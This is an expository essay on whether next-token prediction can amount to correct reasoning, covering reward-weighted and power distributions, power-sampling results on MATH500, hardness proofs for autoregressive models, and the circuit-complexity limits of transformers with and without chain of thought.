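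Under the filtered distribution, every token with a positive probability leaves at least one correct completion open, so greedy decoding and sampling both always end in a correct text. gpm's argument therefore no longer depends on which of the two "pick the next most probable token" means.

The correct distribution is still an odd ideal of reasoning. In the toy example, 46% of its answers come from a guess, because a check on the final answer accepts lucky guesses as well as calculations. A stricter checker such as Lean would reject the guess, but it would accept a proof padded with valid but useless lines such as "it rained last night and it rained last night". Such padding is rare only because the base model rarely produces it.

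A third candidate replaces the yes-or-no check with a reward *R*, which can take any value:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')}}$$

The reference model *p*_ref is usually the model as it was before reward training. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 gains a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in its odds. No other distribution does better on average reward minus KL divergence from the reference model, which is a common objective in reinforcement learning for language models. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that when the reward for a correct answer grows without limit, *p*\* turns into the filtered distribution. With a reward of 3 for answering 4 and nothing for answering 5, it is already close:

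| Distribution | Starts by planning | Answers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 71% |
| Correct answers only | 54% | 100% |
| Reward-weighted (reward of 3) | 53% | 98% |

The reward now determines which distribution counts as correct. A reward for flattery defines a distribution as precisely as a reward for accuracy does. Any distribution *p* that gives nonzero probability to the same texts as the reference model is the reward-weighted distribution for some reward, namely ln(*p*/*p*_ref).

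Premise 4 is strong for formal proofs. A checker determines which texts are correct, even if nobody has ever seen one that passes. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so if a statement has a proof, the filtered distribution over its proofs exists before anyone finds one. It exists only in a weak sense, because the proof might have a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ under the base model. A condolence letter has no such checker, and two sensible people could want different distributions. gpm limited the claim to deduction, where the premise is strongest.

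### How the right next token depends on the future

Blondel and colleagues worked out what choosing the right token requires if the target is the reward-weighted distribution. Their work bears on the common objection that a system choosing one token at a time can't be looking ahead. The paper compares autoregressive models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score and turn the scores into probabilities.

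An autoregressive model gives each possible next token *y*, in a context *s*, a score *q*(*s*, *y*), and the token's probability is proportional to *e* to the power of that score. Let *r*(*s*, *y*) be the immediate reward for adding *y*, including the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. If the reward depends on the finished text, it all arrives with the last token. The right scores then follow by working backwards:

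1. For a token that ends the text, nothing comes afterwards, so *q* is just *r*.
2. For any context *s*, combine the scores of all possible next tokens into one number, the value of that context:

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_j e^{q(s,j)}$$

3. For a token that does not end the text, add its immediate reward to the value of the context it leads to, where *s* + *y* is the text with *y* appended:

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s+y)$$

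4. Repeat until the start of the answer.

The value of a context combines the exponentiated total rewards of every possible way to finish the text. It behaves like a soft maximum, so one excellent continuation raises it a lot, and many fairly good ones can too.

In the 2 + 2 example with a reward of 3, the value after "plan" is ln(0.95*e*³ + 0.05), or 2.95, and the value after "guess" is 2.44. Adding the logarithms of the original model's probabilities, 0.4 for "plan" and 0.6 for "guess", gives scores of about 2.04 and 1.93. The probability of "plan" therefore rises from 40% to 53%, even though the reward comes only with the answer.

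Choosing the next token correctly therefore requires taking into account the text that could follow it. This recursion was known in reinforcement learning as the soft Bellman equation, and Blondel and colleagues show that for text it follows from the chain rule of probability alone. This answers the objection to producing text one token at a time. Finding out whether real models plan requires experiments on their internal workings.

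The result also means that, for each score, the network has to estimate a sum over all possible futures from only the text so far. The equivalence is exact for arbitrary functions. For a real network, the paper proves that the KL divergence from the target is at most 2*T* times the largest error in any score, where *T* is the maximum length. With 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.001, that allows a divergence of 2, which is considerable. The experiments used vocabularies and texts small enough to compute every sum exactly. Both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts, but that is only weak evidence about training at full size.

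*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that training on real prefixes can fail to teach planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound and the difficulty is in reaching its minimum. That seems mathematically right, but it doesn't solve the problem for training runs that fall short of the minimum. Their account also leaves room for a chain of thought to help. Nicolini (2026), in *From zero-shot decoding to grand-canonical reasoning*, suggests that a network with finite capacity can only roughly estimate the value of a context, and that each written step gives it a new context from which to estimate again.

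### Sharpening whole texts or single tokens

In the language of four texts, greedy decoding chooses *a* first because its probability is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for *b*. It can then only produce a text with probability 0.2, so it misses the most probable text, which starts with *b*.

Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities of the first token, to 0.36 and 0.16, and rescales them, so *a* rises to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favors *b* instead. The three texts with *a* get 0.04 each, or 0.12 together, and the text with *b* gets 0.16, so *b* has 57% after rescaling.

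The distribution that results from raising whole-text probabilities to a power *α* and rescaling them is the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^\alpha$$

This distribution is a special case of the reward-weighted distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the reward here is the model's own log-probability for the text, multiplied by a constant. Blondel's recursion therefore applies. In Ji and colleagues' convenient form of the resulting rule, each token's low-temperature weight is multiplied by the sum of the powered probabilities of all its continuations. That sum is 3 × (1/3)², or one third, after *a* and 1 after *b*. Multiplying gives 0.12 and 0.16, as before.

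The gap widens at higher powers. With *α* = 4, the power distribution gives *b* a probability of 84%, while the matching temperature of 0.25 gives *a* 84%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart, even for texts of two tokens. In the 2 + 2 example with *α* = 4, sampling from the power distribution gives the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 74% for low-temperature sampling.

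Sharpening the distribution over whole answers should plausibly help with reasoning. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sharpen Without Search* that a model can assign the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one and still usually give a wrong one, because the wrong answers together are more probable. Sharpening shifts probability towards the most probable answer, which in this case is the correct one.

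*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested the idea without further training. Its sampler generates an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten attempts to revise the text after each block. In each attempt, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there, and randomly decides whether to keep the new version. The odds depend on the probability the model assigns to each version, raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how likely the rewriting was to produce that version. With unlimited attempts, this would sample the power distribution exactly.

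They tried three small models on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). These are the percentages solved with a single final answer:

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
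| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 |

Power sampling scored highest in every row, and on mathematics it brought the Qwen models within four points of versions trained with rewards. It used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. But most of the improvement on MATH500 came from low temperature, which requires no extra computation.

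The comparison with low temperature is also more reliable, because that baseline varies less between papers. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du report 49.8% with ordinary sampling, Talwar and colleagues 39.0%, and Zhou and colleagues 35.9%, but all three report between 62% and 63.1% with low temperature. The power samplers add about five to ten points to the low-temperature scores. The most striking gain in the table, Phi's on HumanEval, shrank from nearly 15 points over low temperature to under three when Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of sampler with somewhat different settings.

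Several papers in 2026 made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many candidate answers in parallel, dropping the weak ones and copying the strong ones. It runs up to 17.6 times faster with similar or better accuracy. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor by writing short trial continuations, which in the slowest case cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. Their method also raised the larger Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on MATH500 from 68.2% with low-temperature sampling to 74.8%.

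Zhou and colleagues kept the rewriting sampler but changed where it cuts. A random cut in a long proof mostly revises details and seldom the choice of method, so they cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. With these cuts, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 10.3% of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 9.5% for random cuts and 6.4% for low-temperature sampling.

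It is less clear that the power distribution causes the improvement. Talwar and colleagues found that the samplers don't get close to it with a realistic amount of compute, and mostly keep whatever text the model assigns the highest probability. They built a cruder method that generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, while their version of *Power-SMC* scored 70.6%.

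They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method they tried, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. The base version's answers became too short to be useful.

This is because every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1. A worked solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about one in 38,000. A wrong answer given in one token with a probability of 1% is 376 times as probable, and squaring both probabilities makes it about 140,000 times as probable. The samplers avoided this problem because they did not actually sample from their target distribution.

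Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained models toward the power distribution, but in a corrected form. Their method includes a correction that removes any advantage from stopping early, and another term that keeps the model near its low-temperature version. The trained models scored up to 23 points higher on MATH500 than the untrained model at the same temperature.

"Most probable" can also refer to either a text or an answer, and the model's most probable text may not give its most probable answer. Suppose the three texts that start with *a* are derivations of the same result. That result then has a probability of 60%, and sharpening whole texts moves probability away from it. If they lead to three different results, sharpening helps. In majority voting, the model writes several solutions and the most common answer is chosen, so derivations of the same result count together. In the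 tests by Ji and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500 with voting over 16 solutions, ahead of both power samplers, although power sampling did better in nearly all the other comparisons.

### Finding the most probable text

As *α* grows, the power distribution concentrates on the single most probable text. Pachet and Roy prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) that finding this text is NP-hard in general. An efficient method for finding it would also efficiently solve a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows such a method.

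The proof builds a language model out of a logic puzzle, which asks whether any setting of *m* yes-or-no variables makes a formula true. The model first writes *m* random bits, one for each variable. If that setting makes the formula true, the model stops, so the text has a probability of 1/2*ᵐ*. If not, it adds one of two filler tokens at random before stopping, which makes each such text half as probable. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the most probable text contains no filler token, so anyone who could find that text could answer the puzzle.

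Each next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, because checking one setting is easy, and sampling is easy too. Only finding the best whole text is hard, and greedy decoding can't be relied on to find it.

Pachet and Roy use the same model to show that fixing the length of a text in advance can be at least as hard. The texts of length *m* + 1, counting the end marker, are exactly the solutions of the puzzle, and sampling them correctly one token at a time requires knowing how many there are. Keeping only correct solutions is a filter of the same kind. Next-token probabilities can therefore be easy to compute for one distribution and very hard to compute for its filtered version. These results are worst cases, using a model designed to be awkward, and they don't show that ordinary mathematical questions are as hard.

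### The charge of triviality

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. At each turn the machine finds one that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It could pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block held that it had no intelligence of its own because the programmers had done all the thinking.

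A table of this kind can also hold next-token probabilities, with one row for every possible context. By the chain rule, some such table produces correct proofs, and a model that draws from it picks each token from the correct distribution without doing any reasoning. The exact results of Blondel and colleagues apply to this model, since they describe their arbitrary functions as gigantic arrays.

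The chain rule applies to text from a lookup table or random typing as well as to a mathematician's, so gpm's reduction seems to be empty. Whoever fills in the correct probabilities has to do the reasoning first. Saying that reasoning amounts to drawing from the correct distribution therefore doesn't explain how to find that distribution.

A defender of gpm can accept most of this. If every possible pattern of writing fits the format, then the format can't rule out real problem solving, which answers the doubt that started the exchange. But the format isn't evidence for reasoning either.

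The defender can also point to the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible contexts of just 16 tokens, which is about the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, but gpm's claim is about machines that exist. A network with seven billion weights can't store such a table, so when it gives good probabilities in contexts that weren't in its training data, it has to compute them from something more compact.

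The size argument rules out pure lookup, but a compact method isn't necessarily deduction. The network may have only memorized a conclusion, as it could with Fermat's Last Theorem.

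## Whether the correct next-token probabilities can be computed

A network that can't store a full table of next-token probabilities has to compute each one when it is needed, in limited time. The work a language model does per token depends on the size of the network and grows only moderately with the length of the text. Premise 5 of gpm's argument is that this much work is enough to compute the next-token probabilities of the correct distribution.

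Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that, for some distributions, the correct next-token probabilities cannot be computed efficiently, even though a short program can quickly score any complete text. The proof relies on an assumption that most computer scientists accept.

### A formula and its solutions

The proof uses logic puzzles like this one:

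(A or B) and (not B or C)

We write 1 for true and 0 for false, so 101 means A is true, B is false and C is true. This assignment makes both brackets true, so it is a solution. The assignment 110 is not a solution because it makes the second bracket false.

In a hypothetical language, every text is a formula followed by one of its solutions. A valid text of *n* symbols has weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, and every other string has weight zero. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives a probability. A program can quickly find the weight of a complete text, even with thousands of variables, by reading the formula, putting in the values and checking each bracket.

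The next-token probabilities are harder to compute. The formula above has four solutions: 011, 100, 101 and 111. They have equal weight because they are equally long, and three of them start with 1, so the token after the formula should be 1 with probability 75%. The obvious way to compute this is to try all eight assignments, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. Faster methods exist for many formulas, but no known method is fast for all of them.

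A model might not need the exact figure, but even telling whether the probability is zero can be hard. To show this, Lin and colleagues first had to deal with formulas that have no solution. No text in the language begins with such a formula, so the probability of the token after it is undefined. They therefore put the formula *φ* inside a larger one, with a new variable N in front:

*φ*′ = (N, A, B and C are all false) or (N is true and *φ* holds)

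The assignment 0000 always satisfies *φ*′. Every other solution is a 1 followed by a solution of *φ*. If *φ* has *s* solutions, then

$$P(1\mid\varphi')=\frac{s}{s+1}$$

In the example, this probability is 4/5. If *φ* also required A and C to be false, it would have no solutions, and the probability would be zero. Computing the probability therefore also determines whether *φ* has a solution. That problem, known as satisfiability or SAT, is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions can be checked quickly.

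Estimating the probability roughly is no easier. Suppose *φ*′ has ten more variables, which can take any value when N is true but must be false when N is false. Each solution of *φ* then gives 1,024 solutions of *φ*′. The probability that the next token is 0 is 1 if *φ* has no solution and at most 1/1,025 if it has at least one, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 30 shows whether *φ* has a solution. The proof also covers models that use randomness, and a variant covers distributions that give every string a nonzero probability, as real language models normally do.

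The reverse also happens, as in the example by Pachet and Roy, where the next-token probabilities were the easy part.

### What the proof assumes

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows like *n*² or *n*³, not 2ⁿ, for an input of length *n*. For *n* = 300, *n*³ is only 27 million. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a formula has a solution, the program can check a proposed solution.

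A trained network has an advantage over an ordinary program because its weights may hold the results of an enormous amount of earlier computation. The class P/poly allows for this by giving the program an extra "advice" string for each input length. The string's size must be polynomial in that length, but its content can be anything, however long it took to find.

The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. For networks, this means that some problems in NP would require weights whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. More data or a better training method would not help, because no weights of polynomial size would be good enough.

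Nobody has proved this assumption, which implies that P and NP differ. Whether they differ was still an open question in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had just published proofs about a related mathematical question. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, but proving that would not establish the stronger assumption. A proof that they are equal might change little in practice, since a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use.

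Lin and colleagues also have a result that needs no unproved assumption, for models whose weights stay the same at every input length. Here each text is a computer program followed by a complete record of its run until it stops. Such a record is easy to check. But a program has a complete record only if it eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

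### What other kinds of model can do

An autoregressive model has compact weights, scores a text quickly and samples quickly. Lin and colleagues compared it with three alternatives that each give up one of these advantages. The last column shows which sets of strings each model can single out, by giving nonzero probability to every string in the set and zero to all others. Its entries depend on the assumption about NP.

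| Kind of model | Compact weights | Fast scoring | Fast sampling | Sets it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some sets in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | Every set in P, but no NP-complete set |
| Autoregressive with hidden variables | Yes | No | Yes | Every set in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

The energy-based model scores complete texts, so formulas with their solutions are easy for it, but it has no quick way to produce one.

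A model with hidden variables first writes some tokens that the reader never sees. To produce a satisfiable formula, it writes a hidden assignment, such as 101 (A true, B false, C true). It then writes random brackets that are true under that assignment, such as "(A or B)" and "(not B or C)". Software deletes the assignment, leaving a formula that always has a solution. This process can produce any satisfiable formula made of such brackets.

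Other problems in NP work similarly, because every "yes" has a short proof. The model writes a candidate and a random attempt at a proof, both hidden. If the proof passes the check, the model shows the candidate, and otherwise it shows a stored example that is known to be correct. Scoring a visible text is slow, however, because computing its probability means adding up the probabilities of all the hidden texts that could have led to it. The hidden tokens also have to come first, because they add no power once the visible text is complete.

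A chain of thought resembles these hidden variables, because the model writes it before the answer and the reader can ignore it. Lin and colleagues mention an early version called "self-talk". But the hidden-variable model starts from a solution and writes a formula to fit it. When a user asks about a particular formula, the model must instead find a solution to that formula. If the formula has 300 variables and one solution, a random guess is right about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts.

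So the third row of the table means that such a model can write any satisfiable formula, but not that it can solve every formula it receives. A chain of thought of polynomial length adds only polynomial work, which under the same assumption is not enough to solve SAT in general. A long enough chain could try every assignment, but while this takes only eight lines for A, B and C, it is infeasible for 300 variables.

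The same problem arises in proving theorems. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP. Checking a short proof is fast, but that doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

### Primes and the order of writing

Writing "89 × 97 = 8633" takes one multiplication, and so does writing "8633 = 89 × 97" if the writer picks the primes beforehand and remembers them. A model that stores nothing beyond the visible text has only "8633 =" to work from, so it has to compute the factors from the product. That is easy with four digits, but no published method can practically factor the product of two random thousand-digit primes on ordinary computers.

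*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* gives the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An ordinary program can generate any number of sentences like this, with far larger integers, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. If factoring is as hard as most experts believe, an autoregressive model will fail to complete these sentences correctly once the integers are large enough.

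The same holds for any one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, show that for a random *X*, the text "*f*(*X*), *X*" is hard to generate from left to right, while "*X*, *f*(*X*)" is easy. The chain rule defines next-token probabilities for both orders, but it doesn't guarantee that they are easy to compute. A model that could insert tokens anywhere would avoid the difficulty by writing *X* first and then inserting *f*(*X*) before it. Some other distributions are hard to generate in every fixed order.

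Private memory also helps. Arnon and colleagues prove that a model without memory can imitate one that carries *k* bits from token to token, using roughly 2*ᵏ* times as much computation. That is about a thousand times as much for 10 bits, but for 300 bits it is infeasible. A hidden chain of thought can serve as this memory, because the model can write the two primes there and then show the reader the product before the primes. This does not help when the user supplies the product.

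Ordinary writing also puts results before the work that led to them. A textbook proof may begin "let *δ* = *ε*/7" because its author worked through to the end, found that the proof needed a factor of 7, and went back to fill it in. In pre-training, the network has to predict the 7 before the reason for it appears in the text.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this asymmetry to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The internet probably has a list of products, each followed by its two prime factors. Its author could make the list by multiplying primes, but a perfect predictor would have to factor each product. Other texts give a hash, a string computed from a piece of text, before the text itself, so a perfect predictor would have to recover the text from the hash. The results section of a scientific paper depends on the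 outcome of an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to foresee. A writer may also spend hours on a passage, while the network must predict each token in a single forward pass. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than writing it, and that the task can require more than human-level ability.

This argument is right about the objective but weak evidence about what a network will learn. When a network that can't factor reaches a digit it can't predict, it can give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, for a log loss of about 2.3 per digit. Such digits are a tiny part of its training text, so it will usually reduce its total loss more by improving elsewhere. The argument also creates a difficulty for gpm, because if the correct distribution is the distribution of human text, probably no practical machine can compute it exactly. But a model can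 write well without predicting someone else's primes, since it can choose its own primes.

### How much the limits matter

Like the result of Pachet and Roy, these proofs concern the worst case. Engineers routinely solve formulas with very many variables, because formulas from real problems tend to have structure that solvers can exploit. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most sets in P are hard for autoregressive models or only specially constructed ones are. The results are also asymptotic. They show that a family of models must fail on long enough inputs, but not how long those inputs must be.

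Cryptography provides cases where next-token prediction is hard on average. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use a pseudorandom generator *g*, which turns *n* random bits *x* into 2*n* bits *g*(*x*) that no efficient program can tell from random ones. Each text is *g*(*x*) followed by *x*. An efficient program can compress the text to *n* bits by keeping only *x*, so a perfect predictor would have an average loss of *n* bits. If one-way functions exist, every efficient next-token model has an average loss of nearly 2*n* bits or more once *n* is large, so no efficient model can even closely approximate the correct probabilities.

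Mazor and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Roughly, if one-way functions do not exist, then near-optimal prediction is possible for any source that one efficient program can sample and another can compress well. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and beliefs about which functions are one-way can change. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cyber agency called the discovery valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so it is not publicly known whether factoring has become easier. If it has, the example with primes would weaken, but another one-way function could replace it.

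Texts built to hide a secret are unusual, however, and a theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* gives some reason for optimism. It shows that minimising the next-token loss of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, can produce text that no checker below a chosen size can reliably tell from the training text by looking at *k* tokens at a time. If the training text consists of correct calculations that a small network can check, the model's calculations will also nearly always be correct within *k* tokens.

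The size of the model grows only polynomially with *k*, but the theorem's bound on its running time contains the factor

$$(k\,2^k)^{O(k/\epsilon^2)}$$

where *ε* is the advantage that a checker may still have. For *k* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, leaving out the constant hidden in the *O*, that is 10,240 to the power of 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model can do this with a practical amount of work per token, and it also takes for granted that training reaches the minimum.

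Reasoning seldom requires the exact distribution, which is a better reason for optimism. A model asked for a solution to the formula with A, B and C can answer 101 every time without working out that 75% of the solutions start with 1. It doesn't have to count the solutions, but it still has to find one, which can be infeasible for a hard formula.

Lin and colleagues show that, under their assumption, no autoregressive model gives every tautology (a statement true under all assignments) a higher probability than every contradiction. They infer that such models can't guarantee correct reasoning, which seems right. Premise 5 is therefore false if it covers every deductive task. But if the assumption holds and brains have no special computational powers, no person could sort all such statements quickly and correctly either, so the premise would be just as false of mathematicians. gpm needs only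 the more modest claim that a model can find good enough probabilities for problems that people can solve, which these theorems neither prove nor rule out.

People have an advantage over a model that answers at once because they can think for a week before they write the first word. The hardness results apply when the work done before each token is limited, so one remedy is to do more of it. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes models that look ahead before they choose a token, and on several tasks these did better than ordinary models with more weights. A chain of thought also lets a model do more work, with the further advantage that the model can read the results.

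## What one pass can compute and what written steps add

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, which process all input tokens in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from itself and earlier positions, a step called attention, and then processes it. A longer input gives each layer more positions to work on but adds no layers. A 40-layer network can therefore do a lot of computation in one forward pass, but only a limited number of sequential steps, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

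Writing a token gets around this limit. The next forward pass takes that token as input at the first layer, so any result recorded in the token can go through all 40 layers again.

### Shuffling five cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Move S swaps the first two cups, and move R takes the first cup to the end of the row. The task is to find the order of the cups after the moves S, R, S, R:

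| Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| S | B A C D E |
| R | A C D E B |
| S | C A D E B |
| R | A D E B C |

Mathematicians call each move a permutation and the combined effect of a list of moves the product. A model that writes out every row needs only the previous row and the current move to produce each new row, so each row is equally easy to produce, however long the list is.

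A model that answers directly has to get from the list of moves to "A D E B C" without writing anything in between. It can do this in two rounds instead of four sequential steps by combining the moves in pairs. S followed by R moves the second cup to the end of the row. The network can work this out for both pairs at once, then combine the results in the second round. Moving the second cup to the end twice gives A D E B C. A list of 1,000 moves needs ten rounds, and a million moves need 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but for a long enough list it still exceeds any fixed number of layers.

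Some lists allow a shortcut. If every move is R, their order doesn't matter, so the network only has to count them and take the remainder after dividing by five. With up to four cups, more complicated shortcuts exist for any mixture of moves. Nobody has found such a shortcut for five cups, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The example matters for premise 5 of gpm's argument, that a model can compute the next-token probabilities of the correct distribution. Suppose each text is a list of moves followed directly by the final row. If the list is long, one pass probably can't compute the probabilities of the final row's tokens. If each text also includes all the rows in between, the same network can easily compute every probability. Both distributions are correct, so the premise can be true or false for the same task, depending on whether the texts include the intermediate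 rows.

### Shallow circuits

Computer scientists make "a limited number of steps in sequence" precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that each take in bits and output one bit. Its size is the total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the number of steps in sequence.

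TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is the same for every input length and whose size grows at most polynomially with that length. These circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and let the circuits count in very few steps. TC⁰ includes adding a list of numbers, multiplying, dividing, sorting, and the four-cup version of the shuffling task.

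*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects proofs that a transformer answering without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. These proofs let the precision of the numbers inside the network grow with the logarithm of the input length, to about 20 bits for a million tokens, which is enough to count them. If the precision stays fixed, as in a real model, the network can solve only problems in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for networks that round after every operation. AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a result that needs no unproved assumption.

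The result about the cups does depend on an unproven conjecture. Combining moves in pairs takes a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, and such circuits solve the class of problems called NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that shuffling five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a shallow circuit for the cups would yield one for every other problem in the class. The claim that no shallow circuit can handle the cups is therefore equivalent to the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem in P, in which case a chain of polynomial length would add nothing to what transformers can compute in principle.

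### How the length of the chain matters

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Here *n* is the length of the input:

| Steps written | For *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
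| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
| Quadratic | About 1 million | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial | *nᵏ* for some fixed *k* | Every problem in P, and no others |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because there are few possible chains of that length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A shallow circuit can examine all of them in parallel, find the one that the model would have written, and read off its answer. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible chains of 1,000 tokens, too many for this method to work. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for logarithmic chains is slightly weaker than the one in the table, but they knew of no concrete reasoning problem where such a chain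 would help.

For longer chains, Li and colleagues use one written token for each gate of a circuit. At each step, attention looks up the gate's two input values in the original input or the chain so far. The network then computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token. A chain of *T* tokens can therefore carry out any circuit with *T* gates, however deep. With polynomially many steps, the construction covers P/poly, because it allows different weights for each input length.

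Merrill and Sabharwal keep the same weights for every input length and imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place, the network does the following:

1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the current place on the tape.
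2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that place.
3. It reads what the machine wrote there.

The chain thus serves as the machine's memory. The construction needs a slightly modified transformer with an idealised form of attention.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutations of five objects. Even shallow networks learned the task when the chain included the intermediate products, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five answers. Because a chain also gives the network more to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate products without ever reading them back, and these did much worse than the networks with a chain. The scores for the chain are somewhat indirect, since the test supplied the correct earlier steps and measured how likely the network was to get every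 next step right.

### Tasks that need long chains

The table shows how many steps are enough, but not whether a shorter chain would also work. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that for three tasks the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The tasks are deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers that sum to zero with a given third number in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

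Their proof uses a simplified model of a transformer. Wherever the input is split in two, the model can carry only a few bits summarising the first part into the second, plus exact copies of a few tokens. A three-bit summary has eight possible values, so at least two of any nine first parts share the same summary. If the copied tokens are also the same, the model can't distinguish these two first parts, and it must fail on one of them if they require different answers. Tomlinson and colleagues constructed inputs where two first parts remain indistinguishable at every step of a short chain. The model then writes the same chain for both inputs and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

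The researchers also tested two reasoning models. The number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly linearly with input size on all three tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when they set the token limit too low.

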